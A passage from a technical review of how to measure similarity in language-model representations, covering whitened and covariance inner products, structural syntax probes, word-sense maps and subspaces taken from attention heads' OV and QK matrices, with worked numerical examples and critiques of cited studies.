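Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, concede that whitening can cause near-orthogonality in high dimensions, so they focus on which pairs deviate from it. They compared the directions for the 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. Most directions were nearly orthogonal when their language pairs had no language in common, and the deviations followed known relationships between languages. For example, the Italian–Portuguese direction also partly separated French text from Spanish text.

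This is a better test than counting right angles, but shared tokens can still affect it. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so the same token could appear on several of the lists, and related languages share more such words. Recomputing the overlaps without shared tokens would show how much of the pattern remains. Marinov and colleagues also report that the languages within a family form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle or pyramid in more dimensions. This adds little, because four points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form one. Their finding that closely related languages lie closer together is more informative.

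### What each inner product assumes

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Similarly, inner products differ in which changes to the model affect them.

One more option takes its $M$ from the model's own scores. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of last-layer token vectors over a sample of text, then

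$$u_s^\top \Sigma_x u_t = \text{Cov}(u_s \cdot x,\; u_t \cdot x)$$

The cosine under this inner product is the correlation between two tokens' scores across contexts. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect the scores, so it doesn't affect the cosine. Centring the unembeddings also removes the effect of adding the same vector to all of them.

| Inner product | What it assumes | Changes that leave its cosines the same |
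|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | Every coordinate counts at the scale training gave it | Rotations |
| Standardised | Every coordinate matters equally once the spreads are equal | Rescaling single coordinates, shifts |
| Whitened | Every direction matters equally, however little the vectors vary along it | Any invertible linear change, shifts |
| Causal (whitened unembeddings) | Separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and the free scales are all 1 | Any invertible linear change, shifts |
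| Covariance of scores | Similar tokens have scores that rise and fall together in the chosen text | Any invertible linear change, and shifts after centring |

The assumption behind whitening works poorly when the goal is to group individual tokens. Suppose a category lies along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, with all related tokens at 1 and all unrelated ones at −1. After whitening, the category adds 1 to the dot product of a related pair and subtracts 1 from that of an unrelated pair. If the other 4,095 directions have nothing to do with the category, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 64. The AUC is then about 0.51, barely above guessing, even though the category is perfectly encoded. The ordinary dot product does better only if training happened to make the category's direction large. An inner product learned from labelled examples can give that direction enough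 weight to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones.

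## Learning a subspace from labelled examples

Standardisation, whitening and the causal inner product all weight each direction without using any information about the grouping under test. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, show that raw cosine can be a very poor guide to what vectors contain. Using four models from the BERT family, they represented each sentence by a single vector in three ways: the average of its token vectors, the vector of one random token, and the vector of the special token that begins every input. In Electra and DeBERTa, the special token's vector was almost at right angles to the average, but simple classifiers did about equally well with either on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, all three versions were close together, but the classifiers' results differed widely.

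Nastase and Merlo tested whether the two vectors held the same information in different directions. They trained a small network to recognise a sentence's phrase pattern (which phrases it has, and whether each is singular or plural) from one version, then tested it on the others. For Electra the network still worked, so the versions encode the pattern in much the same way despite a cosine near zero.

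They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine can't pick out. Part of the mismatch may simply come from shared offsets. If all the special-token vectors share one large offset and all the averages share another, the raw cosines between the two groups will be low whatever else they have in common. Centring could fix that part, but it wouldn't show which directions carry the phrase pattern. A classifier learns those directions from labelled examples, and we can learn a similarity measure in the same way by fitting the matrix $M$ to labelled pairs.

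### A probe for sentence structure

The best-known method of this kind comes from grammar. In a dependency parse, every word except the root (usually the main verb) is linked to the word it depends on, and the links form a tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that accompanies the original paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, even though "store" comes right before "was" in the sentence.

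Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map $B$ that turns token vectors into points with these distances. The squared distance after the map is $\|B(x - y)\|^2$, so finding $B$ amounts to finding an inner product $M = B^\top B$. The language model stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only $B$, to minimise

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, T_{ij} - \|B(x_i - x_j)\|^2 \,\Big|$$

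where $T_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating, since they have many more pairs.

In the sentence "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so each is one link from "chase" and two links from the other noun. Suppose the token vectors are dogs $(3, 1, 0)$, chase $(0, 0, 0)$ and cats $(3, 0, 1)$, where a large first coordinate separates nouns from verbs.

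| Squared distance | dogs–chase | chase–cats | dogs–cats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (number of links) | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Raw vectors | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| $B$ keeps coordinates 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $B$ keeps coordinate 2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |

The raw distances differ from the targets by 9, 9 and 0. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the loss is $2 \times 18 / 9 = 4$. Dropping coordinate 1 reduces the loss to zero.

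To score a probe, Hewitt and Manning build the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that this tree contains, ignoring direction and punctuation. With the raw vectors, the tree starts with a wrong link, dogs–cats, and then adds one of the two correct links, so it scores 50%. With coordinates 2 and 3, it scores 100%.

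The probe matches squared distances because ordinary distances can't fit most trees. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) gives the example of a root with three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the root and two from the others, so with ordinary distances the root would have to lie halfway between every pair of dependents, which is impossible unless two of them coincide. With squared distances, each link can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. The mapped vectors for "dogs" and "cats" above, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are two such steps from "chase". Steps in random directions would nearly work too, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

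An exact fit for a sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ perpendicular steps, so the rank of $B$, the number of independent directions it keeps, must be at least $n-1$. Coordinate 2 alone therefore fails for three words. Finding the right links doesn't require an exact fit, because the spanning tree depends only on which distances are smaller.

Hewitt and Manning also trained a separate map $B$ so that the squared length $\|Bx\|^2$ matches a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Depth supplies the missing direction of a link, since the deeper of the two linked words depends on the other.

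On newspaper text, their distance probe recovered most of the tree:

| Source of the distances | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's input vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is a recurrent network from 2018, before transformers became the standard architecture. The most informative comparison is with the untrained layer, which has learned nothing about language but mixes information from neighbouring words. The probe can use that information to find 60% of the links, mostly those between neighbours. BERT's 82.5% is about 23 points higher, which is still a large improvement. Increasing the rank of $B$ beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024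 coordinates.

### Separating rotation from scaling

A trained $B$ is hard to interpret because many different matrices give the same distances. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, remove this ambiguity with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (allowing reflections too):

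$$B = U D V^\top \quad \Rightarrow \quad \|B(x-y)\|^2 = \|\, \bar{d} \odot V^\top (x-y) \,\|^2$$

The final rotation $U$ cancels because it does not change lengths. This leaves a rotation $V^\top$ of the original space and a scaling vector $\bar{d}$, the diagonal of $D$. The scaling vector multiplies each rotated coordinate by its own weight ($\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication). In the three-word example, no rotation is necessary and $\bar{d} = (0, 1, 1)$.

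On BERT-large, this probe's distances had a rank correlation of 0.842 with the tree distances, against 0.843 for the ordinary probe. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained only the scaling vector and left out the rotation, the correlation fell to 0.513. It fell even though the weights were fitted to the labels, because the relevant directions combine many coordinates. Standardisation also rescales the original coordinates one at a time, so it has the same limit.

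Most of the scaling weights shrank to nearly zero during training, leaving 189 of the 1,024 dimensions for tree distance. With an added penalty on the sum of the weights, 76 dimensions gave a correlation of 0.835, 21 gave 0.784 and 14 gave 0.746. The correlation falls gradually as dimensions are removed, so the dimension of the syntax subspace depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

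One rotation can also serve several tasks, each with its own scaling vector. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained such a probe on dependency trees, word positions and WordNet's tree of broader and narrower terms, in which "robin" comes under "bird". The dependency and WordNet tasks shared no dimensions. So in the four-word example, robin can be closer to sparrows under one scaling vector and closer to chair under another, even though the BERT vectors are the same.

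### Separating word senses

Coenen and colleagues applied the idea to word senses, also in 2019. They first tested BERT-base's vectors without any learned map. For each sense of a word, they averaged the vectors of its uses in SemCor, a collection of texts with a sense label on each word. They then gave each new use the sense with the nearest average, or the word's most common sense if the word was missing from SemCor. This method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.1%, compared with 64.8% for always choosing the most common sense. The score rose steadily through the layers.

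Next they trained a map $B$ to pull uses with the same sense together and push different senses apart. Roughly, the loss is

$$\text{mean}_{\text{different sense}} \cos(Bx, By) \;-\; \text{mean}_{\text{same sense}} \cos(Bx, By)$$

With this loss alone, training mostly moved senses that were already well separated further apart. Coenen and colleagues therefore limited each cosine term to within 0.1 of the average it had before training. If the average for pairs with the same sense started at 0.6, for instance, raising a pair from 0.7 to 0.9 would not reduce the loss, so training would have to improve the harder pairs.

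As a control, they replaced each trained map with a random one of the same shape. The accuracies for BERT-base's final layer were:

| Dimensions kept | Trained map | Random map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26% | 70.74% | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52% | 70.51% | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29% | 69.92% | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21% | 69.56% | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19% | 68.00% | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01% | 64.62% | 3.39 |
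| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% | 4.33 |

Coenen and colleagues suggest that word sense may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, since 128 dimensions do as well as 768. The right-hand columns weaken this considerably, because random maps roughly preserve distances and score little more than a point lower with 128 dimensions than with 768. The trained map did find useful directions, since its lead over random maps grows as the rank falls, but its best score, the highest of seven attempts, is only 0.4 points above that of the untransformed vectors. Training helped much more in earlier layers, where raw distances are worse at separating senses, so a low score for a raw measure in those layers is poor evidence that the information is absent.

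They also tested how easily neighbouring text disturbs the result. They took two sentences that use a word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined them with "and". In the final layer, the share of uses that were closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. With the trained map, it rose from 2.27% to 7.31%. So the learned subspace removes only a little of the interference, and the test may overstate even that, because the sentences came from the same corpus as the training data.

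### Syntax probes on newer models

BERT is a small, old model that reads text in both directions, but structural probes also work on today's decoder-only models, which read only from left to right. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the best layer was usually in the first half of the network. A later section discusses whether a high probe score is evidence about the model's own grammar. Averages over ordinary text hide a serious weakness, though, because most grammatical links in English are short.

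In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences of web text, and checked which links the probes recovered. Accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart in the sentence and as the link got deeper in the tree. For links ten levels down, the probes were no better than raw Euclidean distance. The predictability of the words made little difference to accuracy.

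Long links tend to be deep and to have other nouns in between, so the researchers also generated 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one factor at a time. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The probes did even worse when a competing noun came right before the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject is "mouse", but "cat" is next to the verb. With just one phrase like "by the cat", the probes produced more wrong parses than right ones, and they tended to link the verb to both nouns.

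This can happen without large errors in distance. The correct distances are 1 for mouse–moves, 1 for mouse–cat and 2 for cat–moves. Leaving the other words aside, the spanning tree drops the longest of the three. If the probe's estimates are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5, the tree drops mouse–cat and attaches "moves" to both nouns. A probe's estimates can therefore correlate fairly well with tree distances and still get the most important link in the sentence wrong.

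*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* examined the same problem in 2019 and reported more encouraging results. In its four example sentences, BERT-large's subject and verb stayed close however many nouns came between them. Those nouns were plural and the subject was singular, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes made fewer mistakes in this case than when the competing noun matched the subject in number. BERT-large also handled these sentences somewhat better than the decoder-only models, possibly because the vector for "mouse" can reflect the verb that follows it.

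It's unclear how much of the failure is due to the probes and how much to the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the training text contains many links between adjacent words, which would bias any probe towards neighbours. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover, or may not encode it fully.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used probes to look for grammar that the training trees leave out. They trained rank-64 probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared questions such as these:

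- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun and the last verb are one link apart in all three sentences. But in every model, at most layers, the probe placed "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat" in the first question, and placed "him" and "eat" further apart in the second question than in the first. The distance typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3.

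Chen and Chin explain this with phases, a concept from Noam Chomsky's minimalist theory of grammar. A phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes and then largely closes off. In their account, "he ate" lies inside a complete phase, which draws the words together, while a phase boundary separates "him" from "to eat".

They argue that because the tree distance is constant, any change must come from structure beyond the dependency tree. This doesn't follow, since probes also make errors that depend on the words. Probes are known to place neighbouring words closer together, which would explain the result for the second question, where "to" comes between the two words. "He ate" is also a far more typical subject and verb than "him eat", so a probe trained on ordinary text might well place its two words closer together.

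Chen and Chin anticipated part of this objection. They replaced the vector of the main verb, such as "think", with the corresponding vector from a sentence with "expect", and left the words of the sentence unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, the probe distances shifted in all the predicted directions. Swapping verbs of the same kind had no consistent effect. So the type of main verb influences these distances, and word order alone can't explain them. The link to phases is more speculative, and Chen and Chin call it one possible account.

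They report the share of layers at which an effect is statistically significant in the predicted direction. This is worth copying because it avoids the bias of picking each model's best layer.

### Choosing the rank

Most tests of meaning have far fewer labels than a treebank, so even a low-rank map can overfit them. Suppose we want a linear map that groups Shani and colleagues' 1,049 items into their 34 categories, using vectors with 4,096 coordinates. When there are fewer vectors than coordinates, the vectors are usually linearly independent, so some linear map sends each one to any point we choose. Placing 34 categories at equal distances takes only 33 dimensions. A map of rank 33 can therefore group the training items perfectly, even if we shuffle the categories at random.

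Limiting the rank to 33 out of 4,096 rules out nothing here. A low rank does constrain the result with the web text that Diego-Simón and colleagues used, because that text has about 255,000 words, or 62 for every coordinate of a Llama 2 vector. With a small set of labels, the researcher needs other limits too, such as penalizing the weights or first using unlabelled text to reduce the number of coordinates. However, that reduction can discard a category that lies along a direction in which the vectors vary little.

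A sensible rule is to try several ranks and keep the smallest whose score on held-out words is about as good as the best. The published values of 64 to 256 are reasonable starting points for trees, but they come from a task that needs many perpendicular steps. Telling birds from furniture could take a single direction. (Attention heads supply maps of rank 64 or 128 without any labels, as the next section explains.)

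### Choosing the loss

The loss should match the score the researcher cares about, because improving one score can make another worse. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared Hewitt and Manning's structural probe with a map of the same size trained on a standard parser's loss. The map trained on the parser's loss recovered 11.1 percentage points more links in English, but its distances had a lower correlation with the true ones. The structural probe's loss penalizes errors such as placing two words eight links apart instead of seven, which don't affect which links are recovered.

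Agarwal and colleagues also used a loss for links, which trains the probe to identify the word each word depends on from all the others in the sentence. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* also uses the type of link. Its probe keeps the distance loss and adds a term for the direction of $B(x-y)$, so that two subject–verb links point the same way and a subject–verb link is at right angles to a verb–object link. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that this polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary one as words got further apart, perhaps because the extra labels discourage shortcuts.

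For similarity in meaning, a distance loss suits graded labels such as typicality ratings, and a contrastive loss like Coenen and colleagues' suits yes-or-no group membership. The vectors need to be centred for a contrastive loss on cosines, but not for a loss on distances.

### Choosing the negative pairs

Unrelated pairs matter even more in training than in testing, because they determine which directions the map learns to use. In the centred four-word example, suppose the only related pair in the training set is robin and wren, both at $(0,1,1)$, and the only unrelated pair is robin and stools, with stools at $(0,-1,-1)$. A map that keeps only coordinate 2 gives cosines of 1 and −1, a perfect result. A map that keeps only coordinate 3 gives the same cosines, but that coordinate separates singular from plural, so the map will also give robin and chair a cosine of 1.

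Adding robin and chair as an unrelated pair rules out the second map, and so does adding robin and sparrows as a related pair. In general, each property the map should ignore has to vary within the related pairs or stay the same within some unrelated ones. For word senses, that means contrasting two senses of the same word, since "bank" and "chair" differ in much more than sense. For syntax, it means including many neighbouring words with no link, like "cat" and "moves" above. Diego-Simón and colleagues likewise suggest training probes on constructed sentences.

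### Splitting by word

A random split of the data into training and test sets can make memorisation look like success. Suppose a researcher collects 50 bird and furniture words and finds 100 sentences for each. This gives 5,000 token vectors, but vectors of the same word tend to lie close together. If a random fifth of the sentences goes into the test set, nearly every test vector will have close neighbours with the same label in the training set. The map could then score well by learning where each of the 50 words lies, without learning anything that birds have in common.

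Holding out whole words prevents this. A map trained on robin, wren and eagle should also place sparrow and heron near them. A stricter test holds out whole categories, for instance training on birds and furniture and testing on fruit and vehicles. Success there would mean the map has found directions that matter for categories in general.

Memorisation seems to be a smaller problem for probes trained on a whole treebank. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained theirs on random trees, the correlation with the random distances was only 0.24 for the ordinary probe and 0.22 for the orthogonal one, even on the training sentences. But their test sentences shared much of their vocabulary with the training sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which syntactic probes did not generalise to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep English grammar but use invented words. Those words are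 also new to the language model, so the probes may not be the only cause of the failure.

Coenen and colleagues' word-sense test has the same gap. Their classifier needs labelled uses of each word to compute its sense averages, so the words in the test overlap with those in SemCor. But one could train the map $B$ on half of the vocabulary and use labelled sentences for the other half only to compute the averages. If the trained map still beat a random one on that other half, its directions would carry information about word sense in general.

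## Taking the subspace from attention heads

An attention head's weights contain linear maps, usually of rank 64 or 128, that the model applies every time it runs. By contrast, a map trained on labels can separate birds from furniture even if the model never compares tokens that way. Using a head's map requires no labelled groups, but it does require finding a head that handles the relevant property.

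What a head copies from a token with vector $x$ is $W_{OV}x$, so if two vectors differ only in directions that $W_{OV}$ maps to zero, the head copies exactly the same thing from both. The distance between what it copies from $x$ and what it copies from $y$ is

$$\|W_{OV}(x-y)\| = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top M (x-y)}, \qquad M = W_{OV}^\top W_{OV}$$

In the four-word example, a head with $W_{OV} = \text{diag}(0,1,0)$ copies only coordinate 2. It therefore copies the same value from robin and sparrows, and the opposite value from chair and stools.

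This $M$ doesn't depend on how the weights are divided between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Cosines between value vectors do, which makes them arbitrary. But $M$ still measures the copied vectors with the ordinary dot product. This moves the choice of inner product from the head's input to its output, where the model's weights don't fully determine it either.

### Finding the heads that copy words

Most heads copy information unrelated to the grouping under test. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a new line, the same random tokens again and "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying it from the first half. In a second prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was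 nothing to copy.

They then patched one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" from the intact prompt into the second prompt. The head's concept-copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax", averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. At the patched position the next token is still "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later probably carries information about the whole word. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

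The two scores pick out largely different heads in all four models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). Concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers and tend to attend to the last token of a word. Token heads tend to attend to the token the model is about to copy.

The individual scores are tiny. Llama-2-7b's best concept head raises the probability by 0.0011, and the next best by roughly a tenth of that, so the exact order further down the list is not very reliable. Experiments on whole sets of heads are more convincing. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top concept heads with their averages, Llama-2-7b got much worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 token heads disabled, the model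 paraphrased sentences instead of repeating them. The results for Pythia's token heads were less clear.

The researchers also patched the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about a different word. The model then tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. In Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 heads, patching about 80 of them worked best.

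### Analogies in a map built from 80 heads

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, turned those 80 heads into a single map by adding up their OV matrices:

$$L = \sum_{h \in C} W_{OV}^{(h)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b. Another map uses the top 80 token heads, and the baseline is the sum of the OV matrices of all the heads in the model.

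They tested the maps on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China". Each word followed a fixed prefix ("She travelled to" for places), and its last token supplied the vector. They then computed

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}}$$

and counted a success if the nearest of all the mapped words in the task was Beijing. The three words in the sum also count as candidates, which makes the test harder than versions that exclude them.

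A made-up example shows why a map could help. Suppose coordinate 1 separates cities from countries, coordinate 2 separates China from Greece, and coordinate 3 holds something irrelevant, such as spelling. Let Athens be $(1,0,3)$, Greece $(0,0,0)$, China $(0,2,0)$ and Beijing $(1,2,0)$. Then Athens − Greece + China is $(1,2,3)$, which is 3 away from Beijing but only 2 away from Athens. A map that removes coordinate 3 sends this result and Beijing to the same point.

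With the concept map, nearest-neighbour accuracy reached 80%, compared with 47% for raw vectors. The best map depended on the relation:

| Relation | Example | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Athens, Greece | Concept heads, about as accurate as the model itself after five examples |
| Gender in family words | uncle, aunt | Concept heads |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | Concept or token heads |
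| Verb endings with -s | search, searches | Token heads only |
| Present participles | look, looking | Token heads, but less well than concept heads do on capitals |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | big, bigger | Neither set beat the sum of all heads |

The reversal between capitals and verb endings is the best evidence that the choice of heads matters. If any 80 heads would do, or if the gain came only from filtering the vectors through some OV weights, the same map should do best on every task. Raw vectors are a weak baseline, though, because a few rogue dimensions may dominate them. Comparing against standardised vectors would show how much of the 33-point gain comes from reducing those dimensions' influence.

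Feucht and colleagues found the failures on grammatical tasks hard to interpret, because the wrong answer was often one of the three words in the sum. The concept map may fail because it is meant to discard differences like the one between "code" and "coding". If it does, "coding" minus "code" is close to zero, and adding "dance" gives "dance" instead of "dancing". This doesn't explain why the token map also did poorly on participles.

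No map can make vector arithmetic work for some relations, such as opposites. "Possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible", which is true only if the two words have the same mapped vector. Accuracy on currencies also fell sharply without a prefix, possibly because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as a currency by itself.

In Llama-2-7b, each head's OV matrix has rank at most 128, but the ranks of 80 such matrices can add up to 10,240, more than the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The sum of these 80 matrices has full rank, so strictly speaking it isn't a projection onto a smaller subspace. Feucht and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to keep only the $r$ directions that the summed matrix stretches most. Accuracy held up with $r$ as low as 256, a sixteenth of the residual stream's dimensions.

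This result doesn't show that concepts occupy 256 dimensions. If the map stretches the remaining directions only slightly, removing them hardly changes any distances, whatever those directions contain. The other two maps also kept their accuracy at low rank, so the result isn't specific to concepts.

Adding the matrices also has a weakness. The inner product behind the summed map is

$$L^\top L = \sum_h W_h^\top W_h + \sum_{h \neq g} W_h^\top W_g$$

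where $W_h$ is short for head $h$'s OV matrix. The second sum mixes different heads. If one head copies coordinate 2 and another copies it with the opposite sign to the same place, the two matrices cancel, and the map loses a property that both heads read. Using only the first sum as $M$ would prevent this. The sum also combines heads from different layers, although each layer normalises its input with its own learned weights. Feucht and colleagues justify this by its success in earlier work, and suggest that vectors from middle layers may be largely interchangeable.

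These results all come from one model released in 2023, and the candidates are only the words in each task. The smaller currency task covers just 30 countries, so finding the right word is much easier than it would be in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Analogies also test relations between pairs, not groups, so they don't show whether the concept map places robin nearer to sparrow than to chair. The AUC on matched related and unrelated pairs could measure that directly.

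### Why an attention score isn't a similarity

The QK matrix looks even more promising, since it already compares two tokens. In a head with $r$ dimensions, the score of a token $x$ attending to a token $y$ is a sum of $r$ products:

$$s(x,y) = x^\top W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{t=1}^{r} (W_Q x)_t\,(W_K y)_t$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of $x$ and $y$. Each of the $r$ terms multiplies one number computed from $x$ by one number computed from $y$, so $W_{QK}$ has rank at most $r$. The same limit applies to any table of scores computed with it. A table of all pairs of Shani and colleagues' 1,049 items has more than a million entries, but with a 128-dimensional head its rank can't exceed 128. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, point out that no amount of earlier processing of the individual tokens can lift this limit.

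A small example shows how far such a score can be from a similarity. Take two coordinates and

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad e_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $e_1$ scores 1 with $e_2$, but $e_2$ scores 0 with $e_1$, and each scores 0 with itself. Such a head could, for example, attend from verbs to nouns. A high score means that one token's key matches the other's query, and the two tokens may be quite different.

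Averaging the score over the two orders makes it symmetric but doesn't make it an inner product. The averaged matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and gives a squared distance of −1 between $e_1$ and $e_2$, whereas an inner product never gives a negative squared distance.

A better way to get a similarity is to compare how two tokens score with many others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the vectors that act as queries, then across those queries

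$$\text{Cov}\big(s(x,y),\, s(x,y')\big) = y^\top W_{QK}^\top\, \Sigma\, W_{QK}\, y'$$

This is an inner product in the same loose sense as a projection. Under it, $y$ and $y'$ are similar if the same queries give both high scores. Like the covariance of output scores in an earlier section, it stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The tokens should be centred first, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In models that encode position inside the attention blocks, $W_{QK}$ varies with the distance between the two tokens, so researchers must choose a distance or average over several.

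The limited rank causes another problem. Chlon and Chlon consider a head that should detect whether two tokens are identical, treating all tokens alike. With $n$ equally common tokens, this takes $n-1$ dimensions. A useful head with fewer dimensions has to distinguish some tokens better than others. Llama 3's vocabulary would need 128,255 dimensions, more than a real head has, so a real head's neighbours will partly reflect which tokens it distinguishes best.

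For example, the cosine of two unit vectors in three dimensions is $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3$. A head with two dimensions can compute at best $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$ or a rotated version of it. In the unrotated version, the vector $(0,0,1)$ scores 0 with itself instead of 1. Many rotations are equally good, so two training runs could produce heads that omit different directions.

Chlon and Chlon trained small heads to reproduce a similarity between directions in three-dimensional space. When they fitted the scores by squared error, the heads favoured some directions at exactly the head sizes that the theory predicts. With softmax and sharply focused attention, the prediction failed at some sizes. These tests are synthetic, so they don't show how strongly the heads of a language model favour some directions over others.

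### Isolating one property of the score

A head's score usually combines several properties. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, separate them by comparing matched keys. For each query $q$, they choose a key $k^+$ that matches it in the property of interest and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, while everything else about the two keys stays the same. They then compute

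$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. For the query $(a,b)$, the matching key is $(a,c)$ and the non-matching key is $(-a,c)$. All products except those of $a$ with itself average to zero, so $\Delta C$ has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which isolates the first coordinate. In general, the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys, and the number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

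To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single heads with 8 or 16 dimensions on an artificial task where the correct key shares two hidden properties with the query. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head represented the properties in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. Swapping two keys' components in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one key to the other, while the same swap in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

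They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models pick out items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. For each of five categories, $\Delta C$ had rank 1. When the researchers plotted the keys for 13 categories, they formed clear clusters, with countries, states and cities near one another. Swapping components in the five-dimensional category subspace moved some of the attention from one category to another, for example from fruits to animals, and moved far more than swapping components in a random subspace did. Some attention stayed on the original category, so the heads also use something else.

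The rank of 1 is less informative than it looks. Within one category, every query asks for the same thing. If the queries don't vary along with the keys, then

$$\Delta C = \bar q\,(\bar k^+ - \bar k^-)^\top$$

where the bars stand for averages. This has rank 1 by construction, however many dimensions the model uses for fruit. What the method finds here is essentially the difference between the average fruit and the average of everything else. That may be a useful direction for measuring similarity, but it can't reveal structure within the category, such as which fruits are more typical.

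A second application shows that attention heads can compare tokens by more than their meaning. The prompts listed nine items in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. Some heads attended to the correct box based partly on the item itself, using a subspace of 9 or 10 dimensions, and partly on the item's place in the list, using a subspace of 2 or 3. Swapping components in both subspaces moved most of the attention. In these heads, different items are therefore partly similar if they occupy the same place in a list.

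The method needs no training, but the researcher has to name the property in advance and build pairs that isolate it. As with probes, anything else that differs between $k^+$ and $k^-$ will end up in the subspace.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ itself needs no chosen property. It splits the score into a sum of separate comparisons:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \sigma_t\,(u_t \cdot x)(v_t \cdot y)$$

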